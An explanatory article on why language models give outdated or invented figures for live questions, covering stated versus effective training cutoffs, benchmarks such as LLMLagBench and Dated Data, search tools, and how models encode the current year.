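# Language models presenting stale or invented figures as live information

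## Live questions and models without live data

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents that ends on some date. People ask chat assistants built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, about things that keep changing, including share prices, the temperature outside, the score in a match under way, exchange rates and today's date. The training documents cannot contain the current answer, because it did not exist when the collection ended. The model can still state a figure, and the sentence can look exactly like one based on fresh data. Researchers usually call this failure "hallucination", meaning fluent output with no basis in fact, though the term fits imperfectly here because some of the wrong figures were once correct.

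### One question, four answers

*Look Before You Leap* (2024), a paper on training models to decide when they need outside help, gives the example of a user asking for Tencent's share price today. The model writes a request to a price service for the ticker symbol TCEHY, then copies one number, $41.26, from the returned record into its reply. The record also holds the day's low and high, $40.88 and $41.27, and the year's low and high, $36.13 and $52.88.

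Without the price service, the model might reply with $52.88, because that price appears in documents from around the peak. Tencent did trade at that price, but the figure is now 28 percent too high. This is a *stale answer*, one that was once true and that the model gives as if it still were. The model might instead reply with $47.10, an *invented figure*, which is a plausible number that matches no record in its training documents. Both replies contain a company name, a dollar sign and two decimals, so the person who asked can't tell them apart. Even searching old prices may not settle it, because an invented $47.10 can happen to match a past price.

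A more careful reply gives an old price with its date and adds that the model has no access to current prices. *Abstention* means either declining to answer or answering with a clear statement of what the model cannot know, so it includes this reply. The remaining possibility is to give the looked-up price, $41.26, but that also goes out of date quickly. Tencent's price moved within a 39-cent range on the day in the example, so a reply that was exact at noon could be wrong an hour later. A *live figure* is any value that, like this one, is right only for a short time: seconds for a share price, perhaps an hour for a temperature, one day for the date.

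*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses a similar list to test models that can call outside tools. A model can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or admit that no answer is possible. A follow-up question is appropriate when, for example, someone asks for "the current stock price" without naming a company. The test includes only questions that need a tool, about 2,200 of the 3,652 because they require real-time information, so it counts every direct answer as a hallucination. Treating stale answers and invented figures alike is harmless for scoring, but an explanation of the failure has to distinguish them because they arise differently.

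### Fixed weights and no clock

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called *weights*, and code that uses them. In its example, a model early in training completes the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" more or less at random. Each round of training adjusts the weights slightly, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely endings. To write a reply, the model splits the conversation into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and uses the weights to compute how likely each possible next token is. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

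When a reply begins "Tencent's share price today is $", the model is likely to continue with digits because digits followed such phrases in its training documents. This process does not involve checking the market. The model also has no dated table of prices to look up. According to OpenAI, the weights reflect patterns in the training documents, and the model does not keep copies of the documents themselves. The choice of token also involves some randomness, so two people who ask for the price in the same minute may get different answers.

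A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Stuff's consumer explainer *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* points out that retraining takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, so companies train in batches and release each batch as a new version. Faster training would make a model's knowledge of news more current, but it would help very little with live figures, because a model that finished training this morning would have this morning's price at best.

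Because its weights are fixed, a model also cannot keep track of time. The same text produces the same probabilities in January and in June. The computer running the model has a clock, but the model receives only what the surrounding software passes to it, which for a chat model is mainly text. For the model to use the current date, someone has to include it in that text.

Operators commonly do this in a *system prompt*, text placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3 システムプロンプト* (2024), a Japanese page, contains the English prompt for one of the company's smaller models. Software inserts the current date into the prompt, which also gives August 2023 as the last update of the model's knowledge. The prompt instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. The prompt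 dates from July 2024, eleven months after the model's knowledge was last updated.

A system prompt can also carry recent facts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that the company suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1. These events fall after the end of the training data, and the prompt states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and that the situation may have changed since. Such notices work for a few facts that an operator can foresee and that hold for weeks, but an operator can't include every share price.

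To answer a live question, the model needs a *search tool*, a function it can call to fetch current information from the web or a data service. In the usual arrangement, as Ross and colleagues describe it, the system prompt lists the available tools and explains how to call them. The model writes a call as a short piece of code, the surrounding software intercepts and runs it, and the result comes back as more text, which the model uses to write its reply. The model got the $41.26 figure for Tencent this way. Fetching a price doesn't change the model's weights, so a price fetched in one conversation is not available in the next.

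### From no web access to search by default

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 without a tool for looking up live information. *What is ChatGPT?*, an old OpenAI FAQ still online in 2026, states that ChatGPT "is not connected to the internet" and has limited knowledge of events after 2021. That was true of the first version, but users could easily come to believe otherwise.

In March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet* that people were pasting web addresses into ChatGPT and getting what looked like summaries of the pages. He made up four addresses for nonexistent pages on the Ars Technica website and asked for a summary of each. ChatGPT rejected two because their wording described absurd stories about Taylor Swift and pandas. It rejected another, about Swift and science education, saying that its date, March 2023, was in the future. When Willison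 changed the year in the address to 2021, ChatGPT produced a detailed summary of an article that did not exist. He admitted that the refusals had briefly made him doubt himself, since a program that rejects some addresses and accepts others seems to be checking them.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, sometimes explained that it had no access to live websites and sometimes invented the page as before. Willison could find no pattern in its responses. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's announcement the same month of a first browsing tool for a small group of testers, said that without browsing the model would "politely point out" that its training data did not cover a question about the latest Oscars. Willison's trials are anecdotal, a few prompts on two models, but they show that ChatGPT did not always admit such limits.

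OpenAI extended web access to ChatGPT users in stages. It released browsing in June 2023, soon withdrew it because it bypassed paywalls and privacy settings, and restored it for paying customers at the end of September (Lazzaro, 2023, *ChatGPT plugs into the internet’s real-time data firehose—again*). On October 31, 2024, it launched ChatGPT search, which it advertised for uses including sports scores, news and stock quotes, with data partners supplying weather and stock information (OpenAI, 2024, *Introducing ChatGPT search*). All users with an account had search by mid-December, and OpenAI dropped the sign-up requirement in February 2025.

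### Where live data is still missing

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* now states that search tools are on by default for all models in ChatGPT, and that without search a response relies on what the model learned in training. The typical ChatGPT user of 2026 is therefore much better placed to get current figures than Willison was. But this default is specific to ChatGPT, and the same models run in many other settings.

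Developers reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies. OpenAI tells them in its help pages to turn on web search in their calls if they want current information. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API. An earlier wording of that page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. So a developer who sends only the question about Tencent gets a reply from the model's weights, without a search, and the model isn't given the date unless the developer includes it. People using the finished app cannot see whether the developer added search or the date.

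A model that a person downloads and runs on a laptop or phone also has no live data by default. Out of the box, as OpenAI put it, a language model can only emit text, and the owner has to install extra software to connect it to the web. Running the model on an online computer does not update its weights. Willison notes that a model file never changes once a machine has loaded it, which is also true of hosted models. Small models built for such devices store less knowledge than large ones, so Ross and colleagues argue that they have more to gain from outside tools. They may also store fewer old prices that they could give in place of current ones, though this is an inference that nobody measured in these tests.

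Search can also be unavailable in a product that normally has it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says this can happen when the user has reached a plan's usage limit or when the administrator of a company workspace has not enabled search for that person's role. In Claude, users can turn web search off. If someone asks about a dose of medicine for a child and search is unavailable, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* tells the model not to give a number from memory and to direct the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This rule covers children's medicines but not share prices.

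Some assistants have tools, but none that fits the question. Ross and colleagues give the example of a customer-service model asked about tomorrow's weather. It should reply that it cannot answer, but it may instead invent a forecast, or invent a weather tool and try to call it. When they tested models on questions without supplying any tools, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, still chose to call one on 57 percent of the questions, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so on 23 percent. Most of the open models they tested tended not to choose "unable to answer" even when it was correct. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

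An assistant can have a working search tool and not call it. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" search when a question would benefit from current information. The model decides whether to search unless the user selects search by hand, so Stuff calls search a patch that only works if the model uses it. A reply that draws on the web may cite its sources, and a price without a source deserves suspicion. OpenAI also warns that search results can be out of date, so a model can look up a price and still return last week's.

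### Three separate errors

When a language model answers a question about a live figure, it may have the wrong date for today, give a wrong figure, or fail to warn the user not to rely on the figure. These errors do not always occur together.

In Willison's trials, errors about the date and invented content occurred separately. ChatGPT wrongly rejected the address from March 2023 as a story from the future, but it invented nothing about the article. When the address contained the year 2021, ChatGPT accepted the date and made up the article's contents without warning. In one of its better replies, GPT-4 said that its training data ended in September 2021, listed in general terms the processors that Windows 11 supported at that time, and declined to give the current list. The reply made clear that its information was old.

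A date in the system prompt can correct the model's idea of today's date, but it doesn't supply today's price, as the prompt for Claude Haiku 3 shows. The price has to come from a lookup or from the user. A warning that the model lacks current prices requires neither, because a developer knows before release that the weights won't contain them.

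## Stated and effective training cutoffs

It is hard to establish how old the prices in a model's weights are. Developers usually publish a single *stated cutoff*, the date up to which they say the training data runs. Tests often show a different *effective cutoff*, the latest date for which a model has information on a given subject. If the stated cutoff is June but the model's information on share prices tapers off the previous autumn, a stale price will be older than the published date suggests.

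### Several dates for one model

Training happens in stages that use data of different ages. The developer first *pre-trains* the model on the large document collection, then *fine-tunes* it on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Developers may collect the fine-tuning data later, so it can mention events that the pre-training documents don't. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists user feedback and text generated by other models among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the pre-training data.

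Some developers publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, this is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Someone who saw only the July date would think the model's reliable knowledge extends five months later than it does.

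Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the information sheet for a model from September 2026, states a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. If a user asks a model for its cutoff, the answer often matches none of the published dates.

### How old web pages pull the date back

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. Each *resource*, meaning a body of text such as Wikipedia, has its own effective cutoff, which is the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The paper illustrates the danger with a person who asks for tax advice from a model that has a stated cutoff of 2023 but has learned the 2022 tax code.

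They measure the match by *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N] ),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If the training documents contain the March 2020 version of an article many times and the March 2022 version never, the older version should have the lower perplexity.

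For Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Within each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of values, to remove oddities such as an article that had briefly become a redirect, and averaged the rest. Raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month at 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. When the low point is a broad trough, they treat it as a range of dates.

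The method gave the expected date for GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, which were all trained on the Pile, an open dataset of about 800 gigabytes. Their perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajamas had its lowest perplexity in mid-2019, although its training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data. They retrieved the ten closest matches for each Wikipedia article, kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20 percent of their characters, and assigned each match to the month whose version it most resembled. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers of the tested models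 drew on heavily. A crawl made in 2023 also collects copies of Wikipedia articles that other websites made years earlier and never updated. FalconRW, another open model, still best matched the Wikipedia of around January 2020, even though its developers had excluded wikipedia.org.

Developers try to remove duplicate documents, but their software misses many. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, and ten copies of one on the actor Adam Sandler. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. The Pile's makers had deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times. When the researchers tested a version of Pythia trained without the extra copies, its effective cutoff was earlier, because old copies from the web made up a larger share of what remained.

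The low point in mid-2019 marks the version of Wikipedia that dominates RedPajamas's training text. RedPajamas was also trained on the March 2023 copy, so it may well answer some questions about 2022. For a figure that changes, the dominant version may matter as much as the last date in the data, since the old value appears more often than the new one. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts a text, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the models gave old answers to questions.

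The paper's main results also come from open models from 2024 or earlier. An appendix reports tests of the method on three models with undisclosed training data. Llama 2 and Mistral again matched a much earlier version of Wikipedia, while Google's Gemma matched one from roughly 2021, so the size of the lag seems to depend on how a developer selects its data.

### Dated questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used a test that needs only the model's answers. They started from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as who was fatally shot outside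 a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the answer was predictable.

Each model was instructed to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" when it did not know. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

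Arranged by the date of the event, a model's scores should fall sharply where its training data ends. To locate the fall, the researchers used PELT, an algorithm that cuts a series into segments at *changepoints*. It chooses the cuts that make the following sum as small as possible:

(misfit within each segment, added up) + β × (number of changepoints).

For shifts in an average, the misfit is typically the squared distance of the scores from their segment's mean. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from cutting at every random dip. The method does not fix the number of changepoints in advance, so one model can have several. The table gives the dates that Pęzik and colleagues report for seven models.

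| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Date the model gave | Drops in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
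| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

xAI's Grok-4 comes closest to the simple picture of a model that knows everything up to a date and nothing after it. It averaged 1.67 out of 2 until late 2024, and then its share of refusals climbed from 6.5 to 77 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged only 0.72 even before September 2023 and 0.19 afterwards. It declined just 32 percent of the later questions, so it kept attempting answers it mostly didn't have. Small models were worse in this respect. After its drop, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 declined 13 percent of questions, against 46 percent for the 27-billion version.

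Developers stated a cutoff for 23 of the models in the study. The last drop in the test came before the stated date for 17 of these, in the same month for three, and later for the other three. Stated cutoffs therefore tend to be somewhat later than the test suggests. The gap is sometimes only a month, but for some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, it is most of a year.

The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, then almost zero. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have done most of the pre-training on data up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer data later. But the first drop falls in February 2023 for twelve models from nine developers, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. A shared cause is more likely, perhaps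 a change in the web data they all use, or questions that become harder from that month on.

Refusals also complicate the results, because a model that declines a question scores zero on it, just as a model would if its training data didn't cover the event. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half the questions from its middle period, so part of the fall in its scores may come from caution that Anthropic trained into it. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals for this reason, but they can't tell from the counts what a model would have answered.

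The questions cover general news in English, just over half of it from two British outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, so the dates may not apply to share prices or match results. Another public benchmark, CutoffBench, uses sports and financial series, but Pęzik and colleagues note that it tests for a single transition and would miss a gradual loss of knowledge.

A model can also give an outdated answer to a question that doesn't sound like one about current facts. In one trial, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The level was the limit the European Union had set in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model based its answer on older, less protective American limits and expressed no doubt that they were current.

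### Knowledge after the stated cutoff

Some models have the opposite problem, with training data that describes events after their stated cutoff. This matters to researchers who study forecasting, because they often test a model by asking it to "predict" events between its cutoff and the present. If the training data already includes the outcome, the test doesn't measure forecasting ability.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it gave the correct date, November 15, and named the summit in San Francisco.

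The meeting's date became public on November 8, so the model may have learned it from data collected after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues do not claim this is proven, because newspapers were already discussing in October a visit planned for November, and the model could have guessed the most likely day. LLMLagBench tested the same version of GPT-4o and found its drop on October 29, 2023. That result does not rule out later knowledge, because the model declined 99 percent of the questions after that date.

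GPT-3.5 Turbo is a second possible case. OpenAI's stated cutoff for it is September 2021, and its scores fall in that month, but they fall again in April 2022. The model apparently had some information about news from the seven months in between. Fine-tuning data that OpenAI collected later would explain this, though nobody outside the company can check.

According to Paleka and colleagues, the only firm limit on a model's knowledge is its release date, because most developers don't change the weights after release. A system prompt can still mention newer events, as Anthropic's notices about its own models do. The researchers suggest that anyone who needs events unknown to the model should leave a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. A model may therefore give a figure from shortly after its stated cutoff without having looked it up.

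### Thin coverage of the last months

One explanation for effective cutoffs that fall before the stated date is that little had been written about the most recent events when the training data was collected. Newspapers report an event at once, but longer analyses, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions in other stories follow over months and years. The training data therefore contains far more documents about an event from two years before the cutoff than about one from the final weeks.

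Several of the findings are consistent with coverage thinning out towards the end of the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data covers the five months between its two cutoffs, but Anthropic does not count that period as reliable knowledge. In LLMLagBench, the last drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores came seven months before its stated cutoff, and Grok-4's scores fell in two steps about six weeks apart.

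Cheng and colleagues also ran their perplexity test on *New York Times* articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For these articles, the effective cutoffs matched the end of the training data, with perplexity rising in early 2020, when the models' web crawls stopped. A newspaper article rarely changes after publication, so a crawl contains no older versions alongside the latest one. The long delay that Cheng and colleagues found for Wikipedia came from outdated copies, a different cause from a shortage of recent text. Both could affect the same model, and a drop in LLMLagBench does not show which one caused it.

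For newer Claude models, Anthropic's two dates no longer differ. Fable 5.1 has June 2026 for both, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both. Anthropic may have found ways to include more recent text, or rounding to whole months may hide a difference of a few weeks. A direct way to test the thin-coverage explanation would be to count how many training documents mention events from each of the final months. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Pęzik and colleagues did this, so the explanation remains reasonable but has only indirect support.

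### The cutoff a model gives for itself

A model has no record of its own training, so when a user asks for its cutoff, it generates a date the same way it generates any other text. Models answered this question poorly in LLMLagBench. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave September 2022, although its stated cutoff is April 2024. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

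Of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. Pęzik and colleagues offer two conjectures for GPT-OSS-120B, neither of which they tested. OpenAI may have trained it to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or its ability to assess itself may not match its training data.

Thin coverage of recent months in the training data is another possible explanation, since a model trained on little text about 2024 might state a cutoff in 2023. This could account for an error of several months, but not for the error of GPT-OSS-120B, whose stated cutoff was two years before its scores dropped in the test.

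Copying from older models would explain an error of this size. September 2021 was the true stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 output the same date in Willison's trials, as did GPT-OSS-120B, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and the unrelated open model OpenChat 3.5. Documents written before a model's training contain its predecessors' cutoffs but not its own, so copied dates would always be too early, as the observed errors are. According to Anthropic's list of training data, the data can include text from other models. However, nobody has traced a particular wrong date to such a document.

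There is better evidence that a model repeats a date it is given. After Paleka and colleagues wrote November 2023 into the system prompt, GPT-4o began its answer by giving that date as its last update. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Haiku 3 gives August 2023, but the model gave 2021 in LLMLagBench, presumably without that prompt. All four Llama models in the study gave exactly Meta's stated date, which suggests that Meta had put it into their fine-tuning data or prompts. A correct answer therefore shows mainly that the developer told the model the date. A better way to get an independent estimate is to test the model with dated questions or look for the year at which its verbs change tense.

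### From cutoff to release

Training, testing and release preparations take time, so even a new model starts with old information. The table compares the stated cutoffs of five current models with their release dates, counting the gap from the end of the stated month. The cutoffs come from the developers' pages, including Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's pages also give the release dates for the Claude models. The other two release dates come from an independent listing, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and a report by the news site iClarified, *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (September 2026).

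| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3–4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | September 2, 2026 | 5 months (some domains 19 months) |

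These gaps are mostly shorter than they used to be. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out about ten months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-OSS-120B about a year after. Paleka and colleagues noticed this trend in 2025. A single cutoff date can exaggerate the trend. For example, in some domains Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge ends in the same month as the stated cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the previous year.

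Secondary lists of training cutoffs are unreliable. They give December 2025 or April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and January 2025 or May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's own documents lend some support to the earlier Gemini date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes the model as a development of Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* associates January 2025 with the whole Gemini 3 family. This is not conclusive, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives March 2026 for the next model in the line. The disagreement over GPT-5.5 is unresolved.

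The gap at release is also only a minimum, because a model's knowledge keeps aging while people use it, and developers keep models available for a long time. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027. If an app still relies on the model's weights for a share price on that day, the newest price they could contain will be about 14 months old.

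## How a model arrives at a date for today

To recognize that a 14-month-old share price is old, a model needs a date for today to compare it with. If its input contains no date, the model must generate one from its weights. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University examined where that date comes from. They found that the year implied by the tested models' grammar was separate from the year the models gave when asked directly. A line in the system prompt often changes the models' answers but has much less effect on their grammar.

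### Two measures of the current year

The *associative current year* comes from verb tense. The researchers give a model the prompt "In [year] there", for example "In 1960 there", and read off the probabilities of the next word. They count "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They repeat this for each year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first one for which

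p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will).

If past-tense verbs are more probable than present and future ones for 2022 but less probable for 2023, the result is 2023. The present and future tenses share a group because English doesn't separate them cleanly. For example, "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". In every model tested, the five verbs together accounted for more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves out little.

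To find a model's *declarative current year*, the researchers give it ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and a request for a story that starts with the current year. Models not yet trained to answer questions get unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is". The researchers take the most probable year for each prompt, average the ten and round the result.

Users see the declarative year whenever they ask for the date, but they rarely see the associative year directly. The associative year is still informative because developers don't normally write training examples to set it. The switch from past to present also appeared with other openings and with twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The weather was unusually warm in 2019" compared with the same sentence using "is", so the associative year doesn't depend on one odd phrase.

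### The year in the verbs

The researchers measured the associative year of 13 *base models*, which have been through pre-training but not fine-tuning. On average, it differed from the end of the pre-training data by 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method. For RedPajama, whose data ends in June 2023, the verb-based estimate was 2021, while the perplexity method gave June 2019.

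This comparison puts perplexity at a slight disadvantage, because Cheng and colleagues used it to date a model's version of Wikipedia. The verbs draw on every kind of document, so they better indicate when the data as a whole ends, though the date they give still tends to be too early. The associative year was early for eight of the 13 models, right for four and late for one.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which this version of the test placed in January 2029.

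The researchers could examine OLMo2's training data because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes it. The model is pre-trained first on a large collection of web pages, then on a smaller, more carefully selected collection. The researchers counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples from both. Applying the same rule to the counts alone gave a current year of 2020 for the web pages and 2024 for the selected documents. Between the two stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model. It stayed fairly stable within each stage. The models apparently learned which year to treat as the present from the tenses that writers had used for each year.

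The dates implied by the models' factual answers were much less consistent. The researchers asked OLMo2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies that the current year is between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 to only 4 percent of these prompts, a real but older answer to 81 percent, and an invented one to 15 percent. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half of the prompts.

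*Set the Clock* (2024) had already reported a similar lag in Llama 2. Meta's model had training data up to 2022, but it answered most questions about changing facts as if the year were about 2019. A model can therefore use verb tenses that suit a date near its cutoff while giving facts from years earlier, and the facts matter more to someone asking about a price.

### The year a model states

Before fine-tuning, the OLMo2 models did not strongly favor any one year as the current year. The small model's ten answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's answers averaged 2016. Both models assigned only about 6 percent probability to the year they gave.

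After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models gave 2023 for all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60 and 53 percent. The training data's cutoff is in 2023, which is also the year that appears most often in the fine-tuning examples. Later training steps changed the answer very little.

Fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the models to answer questions consistently or by teaching them a particular year. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the small model again after deleting every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed about a quarter of the examples. The model then gave 2021 for nine of the ten prompts and no year for the other, but the probability of its answering 2021 was only 19 percent. Practice in answering questions was therefore enough to make the model's answers agree, but not to change them to 2023.

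They then kept all the examples but shifted the years in them, adding or subtracting a fixed amount from every number between 1000 and 9999. They tried eight different shifts. Adding 200 produced a model that gave the year as 2223, and subtracting 35 produced one that gave 1988. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the year the shift implied, and the eighth was off by one year. At least for OLMo2, the stated year therefore depends mainly on the years in the fine-tuning examples.

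A model gives a year that is already over because people write its fine-tuning examples before its release and use the year of writing as the current year. Unless the developer adds something else, the model learns to repeat that year. OLMo2 gave the year as 2023 but first appeared in 2024, so its answer was wrong even for its first users.

### Different mechanisms inside the model

The two years could still come from one stored value that the model uses in different ways. The researchers looked for such a value in OLMo2-7B by changing the model's calculations partway through and observing the output.

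A model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, and the next layer adjusts them. Suppose the model is given "In 1960, there" in one run and "In 2040, there" in another. The researchers search for one combination of the numbers at the year's last token, copy its value from the 2040 run into the 1960 run, and let the model continue. If that combination encodes whether the year is past or future, the next word should change from "was" to a present or future verb.

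It did change when they made the swap at any layer from the fourth to the 22nd. Swapping a random combination had no such effect. In the early layers the swap even worked with numbers from sums, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789 is", so the model seems to process anything that looks like a year in the same way at first. The researchers compare the way the model retrieves a tense from a year to factual recall, such as retrieving a capital from the name of a country.

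For the declarative year, the researchers used a cruder test. They set the output of five neighboring layers to zero for one token at a time and measured how much the predicted year changed. If all requests for the date used one mechanism, the same kinds of tokens and layers should matter each time. But the tokens and layers that mattered varied across "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?" and two shorter versions. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models are known to attend heavily to the first token regardless of its meaning.

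There is good evidence for a specific mechanism behind verb tense, but no sign of a shared one behind the stated year. The second result is weaker because the search covered four wordings in one fairly small model and could have missed a mechanism. The results of trying to change each year support the same conclusion more directly.

### Setting the year from outside

A downloaded model can receive a date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined six open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS. Each comes with a *chat template*, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and all six templates insert a date. Five use the date from the computer's clock unless someone sets a different date. A model on a laptop may therefore get the right date without its owner setting one, if the software applies the template.

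Llama's template also gives December 2023 as the training cutoff, so some of the Llama models that Pęzik and colleagues tested may have copied their correct answer from it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the line "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a small OLMo2 model that they had fine-tuned with a similar line for 2023. The model stated the target year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7 percent of the time. Without the fine-tuning, the rates were 50.7 and 1.4 percent. Across all these trials, the year implied by the tenses was never before 2019 or after 2030.

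The researchers also tried to change the year in the model's weights, using the fine-tuning with shifted years and *weight editing*, which calculates a small change to selected weights to replace one association with another. The table compares the methods for eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

| Method | Stated year exactly on target | Year in the verbs exactly on target |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, after matching fine-tuning | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
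| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The edits aimed at verb tense never missed the target year by more than six years, but the edited models still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. No method reliably changed both the verb tense and the stated year.

Most of these tests used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The prompting test also covered larger models, including nine from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model stated the target year every time, and its verb tenses matched that year for 53 percent of the targets. Every other model's tenses matched less than 40 percent of the time. Larger models were not always better even at stating the year. The 27-billion-parameter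 Gemma model stated the target year in only 30 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for the 12-billion version.

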